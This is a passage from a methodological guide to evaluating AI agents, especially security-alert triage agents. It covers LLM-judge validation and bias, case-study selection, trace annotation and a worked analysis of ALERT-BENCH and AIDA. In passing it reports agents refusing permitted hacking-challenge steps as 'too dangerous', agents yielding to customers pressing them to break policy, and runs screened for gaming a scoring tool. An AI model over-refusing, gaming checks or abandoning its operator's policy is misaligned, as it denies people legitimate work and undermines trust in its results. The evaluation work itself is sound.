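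The experts agreed well about completeness (0.63 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders) but poorly about the other three qualities (0.12–0.27), so no judge can closely match expert opinion on those three.

The researchers then compared four models with the experts' majority vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it best overall, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5. Giving Gemini 20 of the human-graded outputs as examples raised its alignment on the other ten from 0.80 to 0.86. Alignment gives half credit for a score that is one step off on a three-step scale. Ten outputs with four scores each make 40 scores, so the gain is equivalent to about five one-step corrections.

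The direction of the errors is more informative than the overall figure. Before this adjustment, Gemini was stricter than the experts in all seven disagreements about completeness and more generous in all four about structure. In two of the completeness disagreements, an expert noticed the same missing column as Gemini but still called the answer complete. Gemini applied the written criteria literally, while the experts considered whether the answer was good enough to use. In such cases, it may be better to change the criteria than the judge.

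The researchers used the adjusted judge to grade 70 new outputs. The agent had made the right tool calls in 90% of them, but only 43% of the answers were complete. It often left the tool results out of its answer, so the instructions for writing the answer needed fixing, not the choice of tools.

For a monitoring agent, an evaluator can validate a judge as follows:

1. Collect reports with plenty of bad claims, adding weak ones on purpose if necessary. Granqvist and colleagues had no clearly negative examples for relevance or structure, so their kappas for these say little.
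2. Have at least two experts grade them independently, and report how well they agree.
3. Use some of the graded reports to adjust the judge's instructions and keep the rest for the test.
4. For each quality, report kappa, the share of bad claims the judge passes and the share of good claims it rejects.
5. Run the judge several times on the same reports.
6. Repeat the test when the judge's model, the rubric or the kind of case changes.

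The two error rates in step 4 show how the judge distorts a comparison between agents. The careful judge in the example above passes 40% of bad claims and about 96% of good ones. If 90% of one agent's claims are good and 70% of another's are, the judge passes about 90% of the first agent's claims and 79% of the second's. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11 because the worse agent makes more bad claims, and the judge passes 40% of those.

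Rerunning the judge, as in step 5, shows only whether it is consistent. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 but strongly favoured answers in one position. Anyone who has a judge compare two reports should therefore run each comparison in both orders. A good result on one public benchmark doesn't show that a judge is reliable either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another.

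### Length and confident tone

Evaluators often worry that LLM judges prefer long reports. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives an example from a network control room, where a judge prefers a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the one command that would fix the fault.

Recent evidence on length bias in LLM judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, though they used only one rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) deliberately varied the length of answers and found that two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude preferred shorter ones. When the short answer was incomplete, all of them correctly preferred the longer one.

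*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) suggests that newer judges may have the opposite bias. When the better of two answers was wordier, the five LLM judges from 2026 changed 10–19 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, presumably because they marked the answer down for padding. In the paper's other length test, they changed at most three. Across all 12 bias tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts per 100, close to GPT-4o's 8.7.

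Grading that rewards confident wording is a particular risk for monitoring reports, because an honest report often has to express doubt. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding human graders won't necessarily correct this bias. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested.

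An evaluator can test a judge for style bias by rewriting a few reports in hedged, confident and padded versions without changing the facts. Any difference in the accuracy scores is bias. Splitting reports into claims before grading helps because the judge no longer sees the style, but the split has to preserve real doubt, since "the login may be malicious" and "the login is malicious" are different claims.

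Letting the judge reason before it answers may also help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made judges more robust against every kind of bias tested. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that allow this, so those models might do better in normal use. It is also sensible to use a judge from a different model family than the agent, since judges can favour text from their own model. Tamhane and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both agent and judge, and acknowledge this risk.

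### When experts are still needed

Organisations that use agents still rely heavily on people to check them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents between July and October 2025. Among those whose agents were in use or in a pilot, 31 answered a question about how they evaluate them, and could name several methods:

| Method | Share of respondents |
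|---|---|
| Checking by people | 74% |
| LLM judge | 52% |
| Both of these | 39% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

The exact percentages mean little because there were so few answers. They imply that about 12 of the 16 respondents who used an LLM judge also had people check the results. Most respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and practice may have changed since 2025.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had no formal set of test cases. Every team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. In two cases, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts check the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Experts are hard to replace because some errors surface late. For example, errors by one agent that prepares insurance approvals come to light only through financial losses or delays for patients, when it is far too late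 to correct the answer.

Experts have to write the expected findings for monitoring reports and grade the reports used to validate the judge. They should also decide whether an unexpected finding is real and whether a recommended action would be safe, unless the judge has proved reliable on those questions. When a new type of attack or fault appears, experts need to grade reports again because the earlier validation didn't cover it.

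The random sample of high-confidence cases is essential, because no other part of this process would reveal errors that the judge makes confidently. It also has to be large. If experts check 50 such reports and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to check about 300 reports without finding a mistake.

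## Choosing, reading and reporting case studies

Rubrics and checklists catch only the faults someone thought to look for. Finding the rest requires reading whole runs. A case study reports one such reading in enough detail for readers to check it.

A single case can show how the agent got from the evidence to its verdict. It can reveal a failure that nobody was measuring. It can also test an explanation, since one counterexample refutes a claim such as "the agent always checks the login history before closing an alert". However, a single case can't show how often a behavior or failure occurs.

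How much an evaluator needs to read depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that delete databases. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to establish the danger. Suspected deletions are rare and easy to check by hand, so the search should be broad to miss as few deletions as possible. A claim that some behaviour makes failure more likely needs counts of that behaviour in both successful and failed runs.

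Reading individual cases can also show that a score is wrong. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write instructions for LLM judges, then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents.

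These figures imply that agents averaged only 1.6% on the flawed tasks, as one would expect if most were impossible. But the search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was better suited to finding flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. An evaluator who wants to catch both kinds of flaw has to read successes too.

### Choosing the cases

The selection rule has to come before the reading, because otherwise the most vivid runs tend to end up in the report. A reasonable procedure is:

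1. Write down the rule and the number of runs to read.
2. Sort the runs by verdict (right or wrong) and investigation (sound or unsound), and draw some at random from each of the four groups.
3. Add extreme cases, such as the longest and shortest runs.
4. Add cases on which graders disagree.
5. Report the size of each group, how many runs the readers read, and why they chose each published case.

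Sorting the runs first matters because most verdicts are right. Agent A got 950 of its 1,000 verdicts right, so a plain random sample of 40 runs would contain about two wrong ones. Suppose its runs divide as follows, and the readers take ten from each group:

| Group | Runs | Runs read | Runs read in which the agent confused two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound investigation | 800 | 10 | 0 |
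| Right verdict, unsound investigation | 150 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, sound investigation | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, unsound investigation | 30 | 10 | 5 |

The agent confused two accounts in 12.5% of the runs read. But half of the last group is only 15 runs, so the best estimate for all 1,000 runs is 1.5%. This estimate is very uncertain, because finding no examples in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, which would be more than 200 runs in the largest group.

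For a monitoring agent, it also makes sense to separate missed events from false alarms, since they have different consequences. Agent A missed only ten events, so it is practical to read all of them.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest adding other runs, such as successes with suspiciously few steps, which may involve a shortcut, and runs that hit their length limit, which may point to a broken tool. They also recommend tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, and extra examples of rare but important cases. To cover more runs, a reader can look at only the beginning and end of some, or at the few messages around an event of interest.

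A much weaker approach is to show one success and one failure without explaining the choice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that recommends stroke treatments, presenting the two cases as "representative". In one, the system recommended the right treatment without inventing or omitting anything. In the other, it identified the relevant details but then invented something that led it to the wrong treatment.

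These cases are fine as illustrations, but the evidence about how often errors occur comes from separate counts. Across six models, an average of 20.6% of the system's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 33.6% when the models worked alone. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%.

The counts also suggest that the failure example is less representative than it looks. With DeepSeek-R1, the system recommended the wrong treatment in 17.0% of cases and hallucinated in 10.9%. If both figures cover the same cases, more than a third of the wrong recommendations involved no hallucination. Those failures must have another cause, which the two examples don't show.

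### Reading a trace

The first pass should record what happened and leave the causes for later. Social scientists call this *open coding*. It is part of grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material instead of starting with a theory. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) has an LLM do it, but its instructions would suit a human reader too:

- Read the whole log before writing anything.
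- Divide it into chunks, and for each one note the step numbers, an exact quotation and a label of two to five words.
- Label the kind of behaviour, without explaining why it happened or labelling the final result.
- Reject any label that someone could have written before reading this log.

If an alert names two accounts and the agent investigates only one, a reader might label this "settles on one suspect". Labeling it "was overconfident" would diagnose a cause that the trace may not support. Hiding the correct verdict from the reader during this pass helps, as it does when grading reports.

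*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) included an error in its benchmark only if evidence in the trace could confirm it, and treated tentative hypotheses and failed searches as normal behaviour rather than errors. Even so, annotators had found at least one error in 1,890 (68%) of the 2,790 research runs the benchmark was drawn from.

Next, the reader groups the labels into categories and defines each category. A second reader applies the definitions to the same traces without seeing the first reader's results, and the two measure their agreement, for example with kappa. Where they disagree, the definition often needs revising.

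The reader should then look for cases that contradict the explanation. For example, if the agent seems to have missed an attack because it checked only one of two accounts, the reader should look for cases in which it checked one and was right, or checked both and was still wrong. If either kind is common, the explanation is at best incomplete.

The strongest test is to rerun the agent from the suspected step with only that step corrected. Like the earlier evidence-removal tests, this takes several replays, plus some with nothing changed. If the evaluator can't restore the agent's environment as it was at that step, the explanation remains a hypothesis. Some researchers also produce large numbers of these altered traces. *CatchBench* (2026) describes one method, AgenTracer, that uses them to train a model to locate errors.

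Software can help a reader decide where to start. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a system for finding the critical step in a failed run. The system selected the step that human annotators had chosen, or one of the three before it, in 50.2% of cases, and a step within five of theirs in either direction in 72.8%. That is accurate enough to point a reader to the right part of a long trace, but the reader still has to find the error.

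### TRAIL's categories and annotated traces

An existing list of categories can save time and make results easier to compare. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, define 20 kinds of error in three areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Inventing a tool's result, misreading a real one, choosing the wrong tool, ignoring instructions |
| Planning and coordination | Losing track of earlier information, repeating calls needlessly, drifting from the goal |
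| System execution | Missing permissions, rate limits, timeouts |

Four annotators with software experience applied the list to 148 traces from two agents, one that researched questions on the web and one that fixed software bugs. For each error, they recorded the step, the category, the evidence, a description and the impact. They found 841 errors, and only four traces had none.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total. This share may not apply to other agents, partly because the researchers tried to provoke mistakes by giving the bug-fixing agent extra restrictions, such as limits on the length of its output. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, since about 44% of these common errors had little impact, while a rare system failure can ruin a run.

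Annotating each trace took nearly two hours, including four rounds of checking. When reviewers went over 63 of the traces, they changed the labels on just over 5% of the logged steps, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. But only 29% of all steps contained an error, so if the reviewed traces were typical, the reviewers made about one change for every five steps with an error. They were also revising existing labels, which is a weaker test of agreement than labelling the traces independently.

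TRAIL's original model scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18% on the research traces and 5% on the bug-fixing ones. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines *joint accuracy* as the share of predicted errors that match a human label in both location and category. Naagarajan and Streif found that on 143 of the traces, the older model GPT-4o never named the exact step in the human label. They also found that a baseline that always named the middle step was right 10% of the time on research traces and 3% on bug-fixing ones.

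More recent systems do better. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) introduces Sauron, which examines a trace through targeted queries over several sessions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its joint accuracy on the research traces was 19 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, but it cost two to three times as much as the other methods on the same model. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron still beat the other methods at about half their cost.

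### Turning a pattern into a measure

Once an evaluator finds a pattern by reading traces, they can define it, count it across all the traces and test the definition on new ones. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with an example from computer security. Agents were scoring unexpectedly low on hacking challenges, and the transcripts showed that some had declined important steps as "too dangerous".

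Their first attempt at counting was a search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It missed many refusals because models refuse in so many different ways. They then defined four categories:

- The agent makes a real attempt.
- It shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress.
- It avoids the task without openly refusing.
- It keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

An LLM applied these definitions to entire transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

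People then have to check the LLM's labels on held-out runs, as with a judge of reports. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every category, including runs where the LLM found nothing, because any examples it missed will be among those runs. The checkers shouldn't see the LLM's labels. Kirgis and colleagues add that the sample should contain similar numbers of runs from each category, although for a rare pattern this makes precision look too high, as it does for a monitor.

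A small change in how a behaviour is defined can greatly change how often it is counted. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents an astronomy quiz and access to AstroSage, a specialised model. The agents should have ignored AstroSage, because it got 67% of the questions right and the largest of the agents' own models got 97%. The researchers found that 66% of runs had used AstroSage when they counted only commands that named its folder, and 99.8% when they also counted scripts that loaded the model.

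The next step is to compare how common the pattern is in successful and failed runs. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in successful runs, Kirgis and colleagues advise checking the pattern's definition first. Even if the pattern is more common in failed runs, that doesn't prove it causes failures, since hard cases may produce both.

A good measure can also show differences that the usual scores don't. Some τ-bench customers push the agent to break company policy, so Kirgis and colleagues counted how often the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores for solving tasks consistently, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

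The final count should come from new traces. A definition developed on one set of traces is likely to fit their peculiarities, so counting cases in that same set can make the pattern look more common or more harmful than it is.

### Letting an LLM do the reading

LLMs can also look for patterns themselves. In Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), *Agentic CLEAR*, an LLM judge criticises each step of a run and the run as a whole. It also writes a list of requirements for the task and checks whether the agent met them. The system then groups the criticisms into recurring problems. Across seven sets of traces and two judges, it listed 195 problems. Common themes included redundant tool calls, poor recovery from errors and unfinished work.

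To test these results against human annotation, Yehudai and colleagues matched the problems to 12 of TRAIL's categories, leaving out system failures. They then checked whether the two agreed about which of 117 traces contained each kind of error:

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses weighted by frequency | 0.342 | 0.288 |
| Always name the four most common categories | 0.459 | 0.199 |
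| Agentic CLEAR with gpt-oss-120b, an open model | 0.427 | 0.374 |
| Agentic CLEAR with GPT-5 | 0.497 | 0.459 |

Micro-F1 pools all predictions, so common categories dominate. On this measure, GPT-5 was only slightly better than always naming the same four categories. It was far ahead on macro-F1, which weights categories equally, so its main advantage was in finding less common errors. These scores for Agentic CLEAR count partial matches between the problems it identified and TRAIL's categories. When only full matches count, GPT-5's macro-F1 was 0.368.

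The diagnosis also depended on the judge. For the same agents, gpt-oss-120b tended to report general operational problems such as redundant searches, while GPT-5 gave more specific accounts of faulty logic and missing checks. Using two judges and reading the cases where they differ is therefore a good way to choose runs for case studies.

The judge also rewarded agents for complying with customer-service requests they should have refused, because it wrote its requirements from the request alone. A judge that writes requirements from the text of an alert alone could similarly reward a monitoring agent for escalating an alert it should dismiss.

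Wiedmann and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger scale, with 18,240 runs of coding agents on four scientific tasks. An LLM described each run in free text under six headings, including the root cause of any error and how the agent checked its work. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the LLM named the groups and merged them into at most eight categories per heading. The researchers instructed the LLM to name one root cause, not every symptom, and allowed it to answer that there was no identifiable error.

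The clearest result is that a scoring tool increased self-checking far more than prompting did. The prompts ranged from no mention of checking to an order not to submit an answer without convincing evidence, but the share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against some reference rose only from 19% to 22%. In about three quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format. When agents had a tool that scored their answers against the correct solution, the share of runs with a reference check roughly tripled regardless of the prompt, and scores rose on all four tasks.

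Some of that increase reflects use of the tool, and no deployed monitoring agent could have a tool with access to the right answer. Still, if case studies show that an agent skips a check, building the check into the software may well work better than asking for it in the prompt.

The categories themselves are less certain. The paper reports no comparison with human readers, and the LLM saw information about each run's score, which may have influenced its descriptions. To find agents that might be using the scoring tool to search for the answer, the researchers used a fixed rule instead of the LLM. The rule flagged runs with at least five calls to the tool in which at least half of the repeat calls came after the agent had edited files without running any new code. It flagged 210 of 4,800 runs (4.4%), and leaving these out barely changed the results.

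### A one-page write-up

A case study should let a reader check the selection, the events and the explanation separately. This template contains an **invented** case, in which Agent A missed a data theft:

| Part | What to include | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The rule, and how many runs the readers read | We read all ten events that Agent A missed and drew this one at random for publication. |
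| Case | The alert and what really happened | An account downloaded 4,000 files. An intruder was stealing data. |
| Verdict and report | The decision and the reason given | The agent dismissed the alert because the download "took place during the scheduled backup". |
| Events | Step numbers and exact evidence, without causes | Step 3: the log gives the download time as 01:30 UTC. Step 5: the calendar gives the backup as 22:00–02:00 local time, which is UTC−5. Step 6: the agent writes "01:30 is within the window". |
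| Explanation | The first error and how it led to the verdict | The agent compared the times without converting them. The download began at 20:30 local time, 90 minutes before the backup. |
| Second reader | Whether they agreed, and on what | A colleague working independently also chose step 6 as the first error. |
| Contrary evidence | Cases that don't fit, and other explanations | In two other runs, the agent converted times correctly. It might also dismiss anything that it can link to a backup. |
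| Rerun | What changed, and how often the verdict changed | With both times in UTC, the agent escalated in nine of ten replays. With nothing changed, it escalated in none. |
| Frequency | The definition, and a count on new traces | "Compares times from different zones without converting them": 14 of 1,000 new runs. The agent missed a real event in three of these and was right in the other 11. |
| Action | What to change, and how to test it | Convert all times to UTC before the agent sees them, then repeat the count. |

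The rerun is good evidence that the time zones caused this particular miss. It also counts against the other explanation, because the agent escalated even though the backup was still on the calendar. The count gives a rough idea of the repair's value. With the earlier figures of 20 hours for a missed event and one hour for a review, catching all three missed events would save 57 hours per 1,000 cases.

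## A combined evaluation, worked through on security alerts

The study by Tsegai and colleagues, which the mail-server example came from, gives enough detail to apply many of these measures to the same agents. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs from a simulated company network. An agent receives one alert at a time, searches the surrounding logs with a fixed set of tools, and escalates or dismisses the alert.

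The main test has 1,247 alerts, of which 1,022 are benign and 225 belong to an attack. Nearly all the attack alerts come from two automated scans of a web server. A search for hidden directories produced 126, and a search for weaknesses in WordPress, a publishing program, produced 94. Of the other five, three come from a scan for running services and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights.

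The researchers compared five common agent designs:

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three searches and then decides.
- **ReAct** makes up to five, choosing each one in light of the last result.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- **Chain-of-Verification (CoVe)** investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its verdict.

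All five ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Decisions and workload

The counts in this table follow from the published rates:

| Design | Attack alerts caught, of 225 | False alarms | F1 | Attack alerts missed | Alert load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 | 0.744 | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| ReAct | 109 | 15 | 0.625 | 51.6% | 9.9% |
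| Self-Consistency | 103 | 3 | 0.622 | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 65 | 0.550 | 51.1% | 14.0% |
| CoVe | 67 | 69 | 0.371 | 70.2% | 10.9% |

The simplest design did best and was the cheapest, at about 1.6 cents per alert. The five designs often missed different alerts, and together they caught 199 of the 225. Escalating every alert that any design escalated would have raised recall to 88%, but also sent 27% of all alerts to analysts.

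If each review counts as one hour and each miss as 20, as before, even Direct-Prompt would total 1,955 hours, while reviewing every alert would total only 1,247. But counting 20 hours for every missed alert makes little sense here, because an analyst who receives one alert from a scan can find the rest. Missing 40% of the attack alerts, as Direct-Prompt did, is therefore very different from missing 40% of attacks. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the directory alerts and 47 of the WordPress alerts, so both scans would have reached an analyst. It also caught one of the other five alerts, so it escalated at least one alert from three of the attack's four stages.

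### Intervals and paired tests

Tsegai and colleagues give 95% Wilson intervals for rates. A Wilson interval is a range of plausible true values that remains sensible for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If an agent catches 19 of 20 attacks, the usual textbook formula gives a range of 85% to 105%, even though a rate can't exceed 100%, while the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%. The Wilson interval for the share of attack alerts that Direct-Prompt missed is 34% to 47%.

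All five designs handled the same alerts, so the researchers could compare them alert by alert with McNemar's test. As *C2-Faith* (2026) explains, this test uses only the cases where one system was right and the other wrong.

Self-Refine's self-review, for example, changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. If the review were as likely to help as to harm, a split this uneven would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. The *exact* version of the test calculates this chance directly, as for a series of coin tosses. *NeutronGym* (2026) uses the exact version because the usual approximation is unreliable when few cases differ. It also reports the two counts alongside the p-value, so readers can see how few cases a difference rests on.

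Direct-Prompt was right significantly more often than each of the other four designs. Its narrowest lead was over Self-Consistency, with a p-value of 0.0011. Five designs make ten pairs, and running ten tests makes a significant result by chance more likely. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, and the p-value is still below the resulting 0.005. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) likewise concludes that rankings of several models need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

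F1 isn't an average over alerts, so the interval for a difference in F1 has to be calculated differently. The researchers used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of alerts from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. They kept the numbers of attack and benign alerts the same in every sample. The middle 95% of the recalculated differences form the interval.

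These methods all treat the alerts as independent, yet 126 of them come from a single scan. An agent that misjudges one will probably misjudge many of the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for such clusters. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which these clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones. An increase of that size would widen Direct-Prompt's interval from 34–47% to about 20–60%.

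With many clusters, an evaluator can resample related cases together and repeat the significance test on whole groups, as *NovelAPIBench* (2026) does. But the main ALERT-BENCH test contains only one attack, with four stages. Showing how an agent would handle other attacks requires testing it on more of them, because no formula can show this from a single attack.

### What went wrong in the investigations

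Across the five designs, agents wrongly dismissed an attack alert 602 times. In 211 of these cases, the agent's searches had returned no records.

Agents also dismissed 937 benign alerts after finding nothing, so 81.6% of the 1,148 dismissals after empty searches were correct. Dismissing alerts at random would have been correct about as often, since 82.0% of all the alerts were benign. When the searches had found something, 91% of dismissals were correct (4,020 of 4,411).

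This doesn't prove that empty searches caused the misses, because some alerts may be both hard to search for and easy to mistake for harmless activity. A comparison of two designs makes the explanation more plausible. ReAct missed 25 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt, and the published rates imply the following split:

| | Searches found something | Searches found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Missed 47 of 170 | Missed 44 of 55 |
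| ReAct | Missed 47 of 155 | Missed 69 of 70 |

The entire difference comes from alerts where the searches found nothing. A firmer test would be to replay those alerts with the records a better query would have returned, and check whether the verdicts change.

Self-review was the second problem. CoVe's review corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, cutting the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine's review mostly introduced the opposite error, raising false alarms from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records, so it was usually reinterpreting the ones it already had.

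The third problem was that four of the five designs found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may get no further review. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

### From findings to a redesign

Tsegai and colleagues built a new system, AIDA, around these findings. One LLM agent, the Strategist, investigates and proposes a verdict. Ordinary code runs its searches and records the results in a shared log. A second agent, the Adversary, challenges the proposal, and a third, the Judge, decides or asks for another round of investigation. Each problem led to a specific feature:

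- **Empty searches:** the system treats an empty result as a gap in the evidence unless it helps establish a harmless explanation.
- **Self-review:** the Adversary sees the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
- **Careless dismissals:** the Judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation was complete enough.

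On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA had an F1 of 0.958. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225), raised 12 false alarms and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts. The traces also changed as intended. AIDA always found records before deciding an attack alert, and it made 1.44 times as many successful searches before dismissals as before escalations.

The traces also show that the Judge improved on the Strategist's decisions only by removing false alarms. It overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a benign alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Strategist had therefore already caught the same 218 attack alerts, with 43 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.897. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the system never used its option to ask for more evidence.

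A separate test on 300 alerts gave a similar result. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, but the Strategist raised five false alarms and the full system raised one. The full system used more than five times as many tokens. At AIDA's average price per token, that comes to about $7 for each false alarm avoided, which may be worth it if an analyst needs half an hour to clear one. However, the interval for the difference in F1 includes zero.

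Some of the Strategist's success may come from its instructions, which state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm and that, when an alert concerns scanning, details such as the requested path may be the only clue. This advice suits a test in which 223 of the 225 attack alerts come from scans. Giving Direct-Prompt the same advice would show how much of the gain is due to it.

#### Testing on the alerts that inspired the design

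The researchers designed AIDA to fix problems they had found in these 1,247 alerts, then tested it on the same alerts, so the result is likely to be too favourable. They adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts and finalised them before the test. But those alerts come from the same four days, so instructions that suit them will probably suit the test alerts too.

AIDA's results on a second recording are somewhat reassuring. This recording covers a wider range of attack activity, including password cracking and data theft, and only 20 of its 337 alerts are attacks. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. With so few attacks, its true recall could be from 76% to 99%. The recording also comes from the same family of simulated networks and attack tools as the first, and the paper doesn't report how the other five designs performed on it.

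### Two alert types that give the answer away

The comparison lacks a simple baseline, but the paper's breakdown of the sample makes it easy to add one:

| What triggered the alert | Attack | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned a 400 error (rule 31101) | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from one source (rule 31151) | 33 | 0 |
| Encrypted connection being set up | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
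| General intrusion alert | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A filter that escalates only the first two types catches 220 attack alerts with no false alarms. Its F1 is 440/445, or 0.989, higher than AIDA's. The two web scans also account for 220 alerts. If these are the same alerts, the filter is right and AIDA wrong on 15 alerts, while the reverse is true of only one.

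This comparison isn't fair, because the filter was chosen by looking at the labels. A p-value for the 15-to-1 split would be meaningless for the same reason. But the filter does show that the type of alert almost determines the label in this sample, so a high score doesn't require any investigation. Tsegai and colleagues note that the attack alerts are concentrated in these two types, but they don't test a filter based on those types or discuss what it would mean for their results.

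The filter would probably do much worse on a real network, where broken links and faulty software can also cause 400 errors. The same may be true of an agent that merely tends to escalate web errors. An evaluator could test whether AIDA does more than this by adding harmless 400 errors to the recording and checking whether it dismisses them. The filter also misses both alerts about the attacker gaining administrator rights, arguably the most serious in the set, while AIDA caught one of them.

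A fairer filter would use alert types chosen using other recordings. The source data has eight recordings, all with the same basic attack plan but different settings. In *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) scored each alert type by how reliably it appears during an attack stage and how rarely it appears in normal operation. Both web-error types got the top score of 1.0, as did 17 others. These scores include the recording used in the main ALERT-BENCH test, so an evaluator would need to recalculate them from the other seven.

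Another baseline needs no labels. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) ranked the alerts from the same recording by the severity level set in each detection rule. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.99 for alerts from Wazuh, which reads server logs, and 0.81 for those from Suricata, which monitors network traffic.

They also tried a weighted combination of simple statistics, such as how many different kinds of alert a machine had set off within an hour. With weights taken from their other data sets, it reached 0.98 and 0.99. It uses alerts from shortly before and after each one, so it can't rank an alert immediately. With only earlier alerts, it still reached 0.99 and 0.97.

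These figures come from the full recording, not the sample of 1,247, and they measure ranking, so they aren't directly comparable with AIDA's F1. But the statistical method handled 413 alerts a second on a desktop computer, whereas AIDA takes 12.7 seconds per alert and costs about 11 cents each time. Uetz and colleagues argue that LLM-based systems should be shown to outperform such a baseline by enough to justify their cost. ALERT-BENCH doesn't yet show this for AIDA.

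### What the evaluation leaves out

**Lead time** can be measured with existing data. According to *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors* (2025), the alerts are timed to the second and the attack has labelled stages. An evaluator could count the minutes from when the first escalation reaches an analyst until the attacker gains administrator rights. This requires every alert from around the time of the attack. Landauer and colleagues counted 32,302 Wazuh alerts in this recording, including those passed on from Suricata, and a sample of 1,247 may not contain the earliest useful one.

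**Reports.** Each verdict comes with a written justification, but the researchers didn't grade the justifications. AIDA's log would make the claims in them fairly easy to check, because the Strategist has to cite the log entries that support its proposal. Only 19 verdicts were wrong, so graders could read the justification for every one of them.

Tsegai and colleagues leave the effect on analysts to future work. AIDA was wrong on only 1.5% of alerts, so a trial with analysts would need extra, deliberately added errors to test whether they notice mistakes.

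**Rarer attacks.** In the main test, 18% of the alerts were attacks, a far higher share than most security teams see. AIDA's false-alarm rate was 1.2%. If only 1% of alerts were attacks and AIDA's false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 95% to about 45%.

### Combining the results

#### A weighted total

The most obvious way to combine several measures is to put each on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. The table shows this average for three equally weighted measures. "Low cost" is 1 for a free system and 0 for one as expensive as AIDA.

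| | Attack alerts caught | Alerts kept from analysts | Low cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
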